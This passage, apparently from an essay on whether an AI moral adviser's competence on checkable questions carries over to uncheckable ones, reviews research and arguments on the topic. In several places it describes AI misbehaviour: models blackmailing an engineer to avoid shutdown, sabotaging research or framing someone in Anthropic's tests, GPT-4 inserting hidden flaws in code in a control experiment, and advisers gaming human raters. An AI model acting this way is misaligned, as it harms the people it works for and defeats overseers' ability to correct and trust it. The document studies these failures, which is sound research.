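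Yakura and colleagues wanted to see whether talking to talkie, a model from 1930, changes how people today think about the past. To prepare, they had talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 complete sentences about 12 contested moral subjects, such as contraception, capital punishment and married women taking paid work. The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the 12. On interracial marriage, the answer the researchers used for talkie was that it is "unsuccessful" because racial differences are hostile to harmony.

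That is roughly what the educated-opinion hypothesis predicts for a model from 1930, but it shouldn't be scored as two right answers out of 12. People still disagree about capital punishment and abortion, so those subjects have no corrected view to mark against. The researchers also asked for a one-word verdict followed by a short reason, so the model had no chance to reason before it answered. Even the match with past opinion is loose, since talkie's answers agreed with the oldest available polls, which date from after 1930, on five of eight questions.

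A real test would also have to keep later text out of the training data, which is difficult. Levine and colleagues report that some details about the Second World War and the United Nations leaked into talkie. Luo and colleagues found that their model had learned something about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, half a century after its cutoff. They traced the leak to a long-running series whose volumes the library had dated by the year the series began. Their tests detected leaks for at most 1 per cent of later events in any model they examined, but most of those models had learned so little history that the tests could hardly have revealed a leak. They also warn that later social values may have leaked in. Values are much harder to detect than events, since a misdated essay on racial equality might not mention any event after 1913.

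Modern values can also enter a model when developers train it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's responses, and they accept that this makes its behaviour less true to its period. If training has rewarded a model for answers that a judge from 2026 prefers, the approval hypothesis predicts modern answers, so a high score on a moral test is no longer evidence against that hypothesis. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by building every training response from the words of a document written before 1913, although a modern model wrote some of the questions.

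Models of this kind are also weak. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in school science, Luo and colleagues' model scored 27.9 per cent and talkie 35.6 per cent, while guessing would score about 25. A model like that could fail the moral test because it can't follow the questions. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but trained on recent web text, which would help to detect this. If the twin also gave muddled answers, talkie's failure would be little evidence about moral competence. Old text is limited, however. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough to build a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind any adviser a government would use today.

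Even a strong result would come from a different model than the government's adviser. If a future model trained on nothing written after 1930 got 16 of the 20 questions right, that would show that this kind of training can produce moral competence. The adviser had similar training, but on different text and with different people rating its answers. The officials could then reasonably raise their prior for the adviser's competence, but not by a factor of 17 million.

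### Does this argument defeat all induction?

Someone might object that the same reasoning would stop us from learning anything from experience. Bread has nourished people every day so far. That record fits equally well with the hypotheses that bread is nourishing and that it is nourishing until midnight tonight and poisonous afterwards. Bayes' rule can't separate the two, since both predicted everything that has happened, but we should still expect bread to nourish us tomorrow.

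We can ignore the poison hypothesis because its prior is tiny. If it had one chance in a billion before, it has one chance in a billion now. Nothing we know about bread would make it change at midnight. Educated opinion and approval are much more likely explanations of a language model's answers, because they match the two stages of its training. A record can support a conclusion about unchecked cases when every explanation on which they differ from the checked ones is far-fetched, but here two of those explanations are plausible.

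The same distinction applies to human experts. A doctor whose diagnoses are usually confirmed by later tests deserves trust about a patient who moves away before the test, since moving house doesn't make an illness harder to diagnose. She deserves less trust about a disease so rare that no test for it exists, even though her record is the same, because the rarity that prevents anyone from checking her diagnosis is also a reason to expect mistakes.

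The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Real Realism* uses the telescope to show how people can extend trust in an instrument beyond the cases they can check. Galileo's contemporaries could check what a telescope showed of a distant building by walking to the building, but they couldn't check what it showed of Jupiter that way. Many of them also had a specific reason to doubt that it would work on the heavens, which they believed were fundamentally different from the Earth. Galileo challenged that belief by pointing to changes in the supposedly changeless heavens. He also gave out telescopes, and observers' reports increasingly agreed.

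Philosophers still debate how much this strategy proves. In *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, Magnus (2003) denies that it lets us infer truth from success, but thinks it should lead us by other routes to believe in many things that a cautious empiricist would stay undecided about. For the officials, the important point is that Galileo gave people reasons to think the boundary between Earth and sky made no difference to the telescope, rather than relying on a long list of correctly identified buildings. The boundary between checkable and uncheckable questions is more worrying, because it depends partly on how much people agree and how much they have written, and both affect what a language model learns.

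Sometimes an instrument that is reliable in the conditions where we have checked it fails outside them. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree in ordinary weather, but mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a century of accurate readings in London would not show which one to take to Antarctica. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in leading AI models, which reason well about established science but are much less dependable, and substantially overconfident, when they forecast advances made after their training data ends.

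The argument also applies to human moral advisers, who absorb the opinions around them and like to please. But someone who knows an adviser well often has better evidence than a score. In Nguyen's example, the teacher trusts Samantha because she reaches in moments conclusions that the teacher accepts only after a month. Samantha's record therefore includes times when she was ahead of the person checking her, which would be rare if she only sought approval.

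The officials can look for the same thing in the 10 answers they marked wrong. Suppose they reconsider these and decide the adviser was right about six. If the chance of such a reversal was 60 per cent for each answer under competence and 20 per cent under either rival, the result favours competence over each rival by 3⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 46 to 1. The expected score on uncheckable questions rises to 86 per cent.

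However, an adviser that has learned to win approval may also be good at changing people's minds. If the approval hypothesis also predicts 60 per cent, the same six changes of mind make both approval and competence more probable, and the expected score is only 54 per cent. The review therefore raises the expected score by either 34 percentage points or two, depending on what changed the officials' minds.

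## Arguments that moral competence does or does not carry over

The adviser's 190 right answers can't show whether it is morally competent, because an adviser that copied educated opinion or sought approval would score just as well. Unless the officials find better test questions, they need arguments about which explanation of the score is more likely. The main arguments are about philosophy in general, including ethics, and many concern future AIs more capable than the officials' adviser.

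### Rules of reasoning that work elsewhere

Carl Shulman's case for transfer relies on how an AI reasons, not on how many moral questions it has answered correctly. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposes roughly these steps:

1. Write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One rule might require an AI to ask whether it would accept the same argument if it favoured the other side.
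2. Train AIs to follow different sets of rules, and have another model check whether they comply. Anthropic already trains models on written principles in a similar way.
3. Find out which rules do best on questions with knowable answers, and choose a set that is as small and simple as possible.
4. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
5. Test the rules on very hard questions that people answered only later.
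6. Apply them to questions without known answers.

Shulman says that perhaps half the results in prestigious journals hold up when someone repeats the study. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and those studies hold up about as often as they should. Accepting studies this way works because it stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most exciting answer. Researchers in every field face that temptation, so a rule that controls it in psychology will probably help in economics too.

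The set has to be small because a long enough list of rules could simply contain the answers. Trying out too many sets causes a similar problem. If a developer tries 1,000 useless sets on 10 yes-or-no questions, each has one chance in 1,024 of getting all 10 right, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62 per cent

With 40 questions, the chance falls to about one in a billion. Simple rules leave a developer fewer variants to try, so a good score is less likely to be luck.

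The deception test is meant for an AI clever enough to mislead people while appearing to reason well. Shulman mentions an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 wrote programs with hidden flaws that would let an attacker in. The researchers tried various procedures for getting useful programs out of it without letting any flaws through. They had some success, which they could measure because they could check whether a program contained a flaw. Nobody could check whether an adviser had misled the officials about the moral importance of insects, so the officials would have to hope that rules which expose lies about software also work for ethics.

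Shulman's example for step 5 is quantum mechanics. At the start of 1900, physicists had measured the light that hot objects give off and the separate colours in the light of glowing gases, but they couldn't properly explain either. An AI with only that evidence would have to realise that the accepted physics needed replacing, and get something right about the replacement. We can now check its answer, though nobody could have at the time. If it succeeded, its rules would have worked on a question as far beyond the people of 1900 as the insect question seems to be beyond the officials. The difference is that experiments eventually settled the physics question.

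In a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog presented Shulman's plan as a contest between several superintelligent AIs. Each would reason differently. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for instance, while another might prefer simple general principles. The approach that did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting would then be used to answer the philosophical questions.

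Success on empirical questions might not identify the better moral adviser. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answering empirical questions may mostly require finding a simple theory that fits the data, while answering moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two advisers could follow the same excellent rules, but one might start from the intuition that all suffering adds up and the other from the intuition that very faint suffering never outweighs a person's livelihood. They could do equally well at physics and forecasting and still disagree about the ban, however carefully they reasoned.

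Bentham's Bulldog replies that the training that produces a superintelligence might also give it accurate intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and an AI might not have that weakness. Without it, an adviser would better grasp how many flies a trillion is, but the two advisers disagree about whether a trillion tiny harms add up to a great one. Someone who calls the second adviser biased for refusing to add them up is assuming that the first is right.

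A commenter on the Forethought post suggested correcting for known differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the contest should include philosophical cases where we are confident of the answer. That would make it a better test of ethics, but those cases would be much like the officials' 200 questions and would leave the same doubt about questions we cannot check. The commenter also wanted people to ask whether the AI's basic principles are plausible in themselves. The officials could do that, but they would again be relying on their own moral judgement.

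### What people know without checking

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people already know many things they can't check. We know that stars still exist after they have moved too far away for us ever to see them, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false memories already in place. Philosophers have also made discoveries. Serious philosophers once believed logical positivism, which held roughly that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by experience, but few accept it now.

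Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving children, and the ability to do philosophy came along as a by-product of general intelligence. If that ability could arise without being selected for, developers who deliberately aim for it should be able to produce it in an AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

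The example of the stars is weaker than it looks. Another reader at Forethought pointed out that we believe in those stars because we have a well-tested theory of physics, which explains why we can't see them and gives no reason to think they vanish when they pass out of sight. Galileo's supporters came to trust his telescope in the same way, by learning that the boundary between what they could and couldn't check made no difference. We have no comparably tested theory of why some moral questions are hard to check, so we can't say whether the things that make them hard to check also make an adviser unreliable.

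The philosophical examples are better evidence, but they are cases where philosophers eventually agreed. They show that careful thought sometimes leads to knowledge, but not how often it does so on questions that still divide people. The evolutionary argument also has a weakness, because human moral thinking has gone badly wrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that humanity's moral record suggests that fitting AI to human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. An adviser that learned its starting intuitions from people could reason skillfully from them and so extend people's mistakes.

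Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that someone could build a competent adviser. The government still needs to know whether the adviser it has is competent or merely sounds like the philosophers it was trained on.

### A ladder of judges

One way to build a better adviser would be to have each generation of AI judge the next, which Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder. Human philosophers first grade AIs on their reasoning, and developers adjust the AIs until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most of the graders. Those AIs then grade a new generation, which grades another, and so on.

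The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, which often seems to be the case. Many people can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did outstanding work, though few could have done it themselves. Similarly, a minister may appreciate an argument about insects that she would never have thought of.

A commenter on the post doubted that this is true in general. Parfit's readers can see that his arguments are original and careful, but they still disagree about his conclusions. If people can recognise skill but not truth, each generation could be more skilful than the last without being right more often. Bentham's Bulldog considers a version of this worry, in which the ideal follower of Kant and the ideal utilitarian are equally good philosophers who never agree, and replies that enough competence in philosophy may let people see that a moral theory is true,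 just as enough competence in biology lets them see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists could also use fossils, and later DNA, to tell which of two well-argued theories was wrong.

Mistakes could also build up from one generation to the next. Suppose the first AI judge is wrong about 10 per cent of hard moral arguments. Each new generation corrects some of the errors it inherits but adds errors on another 2 per cent. The outcome depends on how many it corrects:

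| Inherited errors that each generation corrects | First judge | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 7% | about 4.2% | about 4% |
| None | 10% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

In chess, developers could find out which row they were in by having the generations play each other, but in ethics they would mostly have the judges' grades. Those grades could rise in both rows, because a judge doesn't notice the errors it shares with the AI it is judging. On a Forethought podcast, the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted that AIs can repeatedly evaluate themselves as well as such a plan requires.

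The graders could also hold the AIs back. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to mark reasoning instead of conclusions, but allows them to treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of faulty reasoning. A grader in 1700 might have treated the conclusion that women should vote the same way. The podcast also raised the danger that selecting against moral conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. An adviser that cared about mealworms might lose marks for it on the first rung, and later generations would then learn from judges that didn't care about them.

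Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and trusting them where they agree. Shulman makes a similar point about scientists, who have come to agree about the age of the dinosaurs even though they belong to religions with incompatible creation stories. Those scientists started from different beliefs and studied the same evidence in the rocks. AIs that follow different rules but learned from the same text are much less independent, and copied opinions add little evidence however many there are. The method would also give the government no answer if the AIs disagreed about insects.

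### Whether moral truths fit together

The case for transfer has so far assumed that someone who reasons well can infer moral truths she doesn't know from ones she does. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, questions this assumption. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web that lies don't fit into. If so, an AI could use these connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

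Queloz calls truths *systematic* when they are consistent (none contradicts another) and coherent (they support one another, so we can infer some from the rest). He illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single x, which is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. We can work out from this that the x isn't in the right-hand column. A detective exposes lying witnesses similarly, because their story eventually conflicts with something she knows to be true.

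Moral truths may not be like this. *Value pluralists* such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams held that there are many distinct values, that some inevitably conflict, and that no common unit or general rule settles every conflict. Truthfulness and kindness, for example, can conflict.

It helps to see what would follow if a common unit did exist. Say that a candid answer provides *t* units of truth and causes *h* units of hurt, and that each unit of truth is worth *w* units of hurt. Candour is then right whenever

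*w* × *t* > *h*

A friend who is about to send her novel to publishers asks whether it is any good. Honesty would provide 2 units of truth and cause 4 of hurt. We are sure that honesty is right, so *w*, the value of a unit of truth measured in units of hurt, must be more than 2. Another friend, who has printed her poems for her grandchildren, asks the same question. Honesty would provide 1 unit of truth and cause 3 of hurt, and we are sure that kindness is right, so *w* must be less than 3. In a third case, which nobody is sure about, honesty would provide 4 units of truth and cause 7 of hurt. Since the clear cases showed that *w* is more than 2, the truth is worth more than 8 units of hurt, and honesty is right here too.

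If pluralists are right, moral considerations have no fixed weights. Truthfulness might matter more between business partners than at a deathbed, and differently again between a doctor and a frightened child. Knowing how much it matters in the first two cases would then not settle the third. Likewise, an adviser that had correctly weighed tenants' interests against landlords' a hundred times would not have learned how to weigh a fly's suffering against a farmer's income.

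If pluralism is right, two moral beliefs can also conflict without either being false, unlike two beliefs about where Paris is. A woman who lies to comfort her dying father may be right to think both that she owed him the truth and that she owed him comfort. Queloz observes that she still regrets giving up honesty. An AI that removed such conflicts to make its beliefs consistent would be discarding truths. The officials can still use their consistency tests, because on all of these views a student's behaviour in class is no reason to change an essay's grade. But they shouldn't expect consistency to show how to rank different values.

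Pluralism doesn't make moral choices arbitrary. Queloz cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that people can compare things without measuring them on a single scale, and one value can clearly matter more than another in a particular situation. He also notes that pluralists can still believe in moral facts. Utilitarians reject pluralism because they think all values come down to one. Kantians who hold that genuine duties never conflict also reject it.

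The argument rules out one way moral competence could carry over, but Queloz allows that AIs may find other ways to go beyond their training data. If a wise person can judge a new conflict of values well without a formula, a model might learn a similar skill from enough examples. *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes that leading language models can already pick out what matters morally in new cases, and that they judge more consistently than typical people when the framing changes. This is evidence that they are skilled at noticing moral considerations, but under pluralism, weighing those considerations is harder than noticing them.

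Some answers may also depend on who is asking. In Queloz's example, someone choosing between philosophy and consulting can know all the relevant considerations and still have to decide which matter more to her. An adviser's record on questions with the same answer for everybody would be a poor guide to its reliability on that one. Muriel Leuenberger concluded that AI advisers should be general rather than personalised. Queloz replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that conflicts of values limit both kinds. A government may similarly have to decide what kind of country it wants to run, which the facts about flies don't settle.

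### Extending a concept as we would

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, raises a different doubt in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Carlsmith treats philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. We learn words such as "cruel" and "honest" from ordinary examples, then have to decide how they apply to something new. Philosophers often do this by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit, a state they call *reflective equilibrium*.

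There may be no single correct way to make these extensions. Carlsmith's example is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. Two people could start with the same values, refine them in different but equally reasonable ways, and reach opposite verdicts. We might still care a great deal that an AI refines values our way, because that way is ours. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

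On this view, the right answer about insects is the one we would endorse after reflecting in our own way. Carlsmith separates two things that an AI would need in order to give it:

- *Capability* is being able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection.
- *Disposition* is actually doing that kind of philosophy, instead of some other kind.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, since a superintelligence would understand human reflection better than we do. But the adviser might correctly predict what the officials would conclude after a year of careful thought and still tell them what they would most like to hear today. On checkable questions those two answers usually coincide, so its record would look the same either way. The officials could learn something about its capability by asking it to predict how people's views will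 change after long discussion, then holding the discussion. Accurate predictions would show that the adviser can forecast reflection, but not that it bases its advice on the forecast.

It may not help to ask people which extension they would endorse. Carlsmith discusses an AI that is trying not to manipulate anyone. If it knows that explaining a choice one way will lead people to one answer and explaining it another way will lead them to the opposite, it can't avoid influencing the result. The insect adviser could be in that position if ministers would support a ban after reading about the flies first but oppose it after reading about the farmers first. It would have to judge which order was fair, which is another moral question that might not have an answer we can check.

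Small departures from human reasoning need not be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and the same could be true of an AI. But differences that are barely noticeable in familiar cases, such as dishonesty to a spouse, matter most in cases near the edge of a concept, such as cruelty to a mealworm.

"We" also covers people who would reflect differently. Carlsmith accepts this and leaves open whose version of philosophy an AI should follow, so the government would still have to choose one. One commenter on the essay also warns against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of good philosophy, because some philosophers think this method gives existing intuitions too much authority.

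### Not knowing what makes philosophy good

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks Carlsmith understates the difficulty. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai traces several problems largely to our lack of a good explicit account of what philosophy is or should be. Mathematicians can state their axioms and check each step of a proof, but philosophers have no agreed procedure for showing that an argument is right, even if they can say that it is clear or that it overlooks an objection.

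This makes it hard to tell whether an AI has learned philosophy or only part of it. Dai warns that an AI might look competent while lacking something important. Its mistakes could also be hard to distinguish from our own, because people disagree so widely that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would then have to either impose one philosophical tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce all of them, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

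*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports part of this by arguing that, without a theory of moral and other practical reasoning, we can judge an AI's reasoning only by comparing it with human judgements that are often mistaken. Imitating people might be enough for most everyday situations, but it is less likely to be enough for questions far from past experience, which are the ones the government wants to put to the adviser.

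People did good science before they had a good philosophy of science, so perhaps an AI could do good philosophy before anyone can explain how. But early scientists had experiments to correct them, and Carlsmith notes that ethics never gets this kind of feedback. If an AI's arithmetic were wrong, its programs would soon fail, but farms would run just as smoothly if it wrongly decided that insects don't matter. We can see moral opinion change and sometimes settle, but we still have to ask whether it has settled on the truth.

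Being unable to check an AI's answers is dangerous when developers keep training it on a measure that only approximates what they want. Suppose they reward an AI adviser whenever officials find its moral arguments illuminating. At first this works, because bad arguments are usually confusing and clear ones are often better. After many rounds of training, most of the confusing arguments are gone, and the easiest way to earn more reward may be to make the officials *feel* that they have understood something. The officials would notice the adviser getting worse on questions they could check, but on the others its ratings would keep rising as its answers became less accurate.

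Dai makes the related point that human evaluation doesn't seem safe once a superhuman AI is optimising its answers to do well on it. Adding more human or AI graders wouldn't help if they all found the same bad arguments convincing.

The drift could also spread to later advisers. If people come to rely on one adviser to decide which moral arguments are good, they may judge the next by the first one's standards, which would create the kind of runaway echo chamber Nguyen describes.

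Dai's criticism weakens any argument that an AI's conclusions are reliable because its philosophy is impressive, since we don't know which of the features that impress us are connected to being right. The adviser could still be right about insects, and such an AI could still become an excellent philosopher. In Forethought's 2026 interview, Dai discussed whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably fall behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. A government could encounter that gap, since an adviser that proves hard theorems is likely to sound authoritative about insects too.

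### How moral truth affects transfer

Whether competence carries over depends partly on what makes a moral answer right.

| What makes a moral answer right | What the adviser has to do on a new question | Prospects for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts that follow from one principle | Find the principle and apply it | Good if the checked cases point to the right principle |
| Moral facts about many conflicting values | Judge what matters most in this situation | Weaker, because known cases settle fewer new ones |
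| What we would accept after full reflection | Predict where our reflection would lead, and report it honestly | Good for the capability, uncertain for the disposition |
| Nothing, because there are no right answers | Express norms that the officials would be willing to adopt | Depends on how far their acceptance of its other verdicts is a reason to adopt this one |

The first view looks the most promising, since one principle would apply to both tenants' deposits and mealworms. But more than one principle may fit everything the officials can check. "Minimise total suffering" and "minimise total suffering, ignoring any too faint to matter" could give the same answers to all 200 questions but different answers about flies. And if moral facts don't depend on what people think, human intuitions could all be wrong in the same direction, and an adviser that learned from them might never discover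 the error.

The third view offers the best prospects if people would end up agreeing. The adviser would then be predicting what humans would accept, and it has a great deal of evidence about humans. Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI can establish facts about what we would value in other circumstances more easily than moral facts that have nothing to do with us. However, if insect farmers and campaigners would still disagree after any amount of reflection, as Carlsmith thinks possible, there would be no single answer for the adviser to predict.

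The officials can't check which of these views is correct either. Bentham's Bulldog observes that even the claim that moral facts depend on our attitudes can't be verified. If the officials asked the adviser about the nature of morality, they would need to know whether its record on deposits and promises was a reason to believe its answer.

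## Experiments on whether good performance carries over in AI systems

Researchers can test some of these arguments by confirming that an AI does well on one set of cases and then scoring it on another. They can't score answers to truly uncheckable questions, so they use stand-ins, such as questions that only expert opinion can settle or situations unlike any in the AI's training. The results help show whether competence, educated opinion or approval most likely explains a good score.

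### From mathematical proofs to research judgement

AI has had its clearest successes in mathematics, where checking is close to perfect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the research-level tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers.

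The proof checker Lean rejects a bad proof however elegantly it is written, so a model's skill at winning approval can't explain a proof that passes. Copying educated opinion can't explain a proof of an open conjecture, because the model has nothing to copy. The remaining explanation for such a proof is competence, at least in mathematics.

But Lean also makes the model more successful than its judgement alone would. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts and Lean rejects the invalid ones, the chance of ending up with a valid proof is over 99 per cent. Without Lean, someone would have to choose one of the attempts, and a random choice would be valid 1 per cent of the time. An AI adviser could also write 500 answers about insect farming, but there is no equivalent checker to reject the bad ones.

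The same models' performance on questions that people can mark only by judgement is a better guide to the government's problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Such research often concerns the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can simply run the project to see whether it was worth doing.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with it an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time and the worst about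 41 per cent, while guessing at random would average 50 per cent.

With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models available at general computer tasks. Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge of research.

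The researchers' preferences are themselves opinions, and before the discussions and the filtering they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Could the models be right and the researchers wrong? If two researchers are each right 87 per cent of the time, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77 per cent

of pairs. A model that scored 60 per cent against such researchers would be right about 64 per cent of the time, if its mistakes were independent of theirs. So random mistakes by the experts can't explain the whole gap. Shared mistakes could. If the whole field overrates a certain kind of project, a model that noticed this would lose marks for it.

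A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The reader also noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better with more thinking, scoring 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest.

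These results are evidence against the idea that a general competence carries over from mathematics to judging research. They also fit poorly with the educated-opinion hypothesis, because a model that had learned to copy safety researchers would have scored about as well as they did. But there may have been too little to copy, since the proposals were new and nobody had published opinions of them.

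One of the models' mistakes looks like a habit of pleasing the user. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Judging by their explanations, this drove 42 per cent of their choices between proposals that answered the same question. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs. Training rewards models for answering what someone asked, so they may have come to treat a direct answer as a good idea.

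Models may do better at choosing experiments, where results can show who was right. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite broader analyses according to which AI now has better taste in experiments than human experts. If so, the contrast with *TASTE* may mean that models learn good judgement mainly where results can correct them, or that expert opinion is a poor standard for scoring their answers. Choosing experiments and judging safety proposals are different tasks, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

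Hall and Myers found a similar split in political science when they compared models with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Study design has established standards, whereas choosing a question means deciding what is worth knowing.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, collected over 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. The educated-opinion hypothesis would predict this, because the literature shows fairly clearly where a field is heading but not which method will work. However, the study judged proposals against what researchers chose to do next, which may not have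 been what they should have done.

An AI adviser on insect welfare could follow the same pattern. It might know that philosophers increasingly take insect suffering seriously, yet be no better than anyone else at weighing a fly's suffering against a farmer's income.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A model shows *easy-to-hard generalisation* if it learns from easy questions and then does well on hard ones. Developers would like to rely on this because people can mark a model's answers to easy questions during training, even if they can't mark its answers to the questions they care about most.

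To measure whether good performance carries over from easy questions to hard ones, a researcher needs hard questions whose answers she knows but keeps out of the training. She might train a model on school algebra and test it on university algebra. If the model does well, its skill carried over despite the added difficulty. But she can still check the hard answers, and people agree on them for the same reason they agree on the easy ones. The insect question may differ from the deposit question in more than difficulty. If different values have no fixed weights, as pluralists hold, an adviser can't answer it just by doing more of what worked on the deposit question.

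Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether improvement on one test for a fault carries over to other tests for it. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents could see scores on public tests of each fault and kept adjusting their methods to improve those scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

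So the models had learned more than the answers to particular tests. They could have become competent, but they could also have learned what safety tests in general reward, since all these tests reward similar behaviour. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they could test whether a method worked without relying on fallible human judgement, but the government has no such test for advice about insects.

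### Training a model to behave well in new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching a model to behave ethically and checked which carried over to new situations. Earlier research at Anthropic, where the team works, had put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email finds messages showing that an engineer, Kyle, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

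Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 per cent of the time in three such tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different material.

| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
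| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well and explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on around 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests barely helped, but adding reasons helped a great deal. The most surprising result came from material in which the model never faced a dilemma itself and only advised people who did, such as someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. The model still learned not to blackmail Kyle, from about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas similar to those in the tests.

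The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no training.

The difference also appeared in a broader automated audit, where training on similar dilemmas didn't improve the model's results and the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had used the similar dilemmas in training two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

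A score of 190 is therefore much less informative to the officials if the developer trained the adviser on questions like theirs. Keeping the 200 questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a developer can guess that a government will ask about promises, deposits and falsified records. The officials should ask what moral material the developer trained it on, and add some questions to the test that nobody would expect on a moral test.

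The success of the advice training is some of the best evidence that an AI can learn something general about ethics. But it is limited evidence about the insect question, because the training carried over from some checkable cases to others. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that it is wrong to blackmail an engineer. The model had also learned to follow Anthropic's constitution, which is the considered opinion of a group of educated people. A model that applies this opinion in new situations is more useful than one that repeats it only in familiar ones, but it could still be wrong where the opinion is wrong or indefinite. Kutasov and colleagues add that they mostly tested small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

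They also found that good behaviour depended partly on what the model was called. In one version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. If the government plans to give its adviser another name, it should test the adviser under that name.

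Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that training a model on good behaviour can leave its values undetermined. They first trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. Both models learned from the examples what to do in similar cases, but the examples didn't determine what they would do in others. Two AI advisers could likewise give the same answers about deposits and promises but disagree about mealworms because they were trained on different documents earlier.

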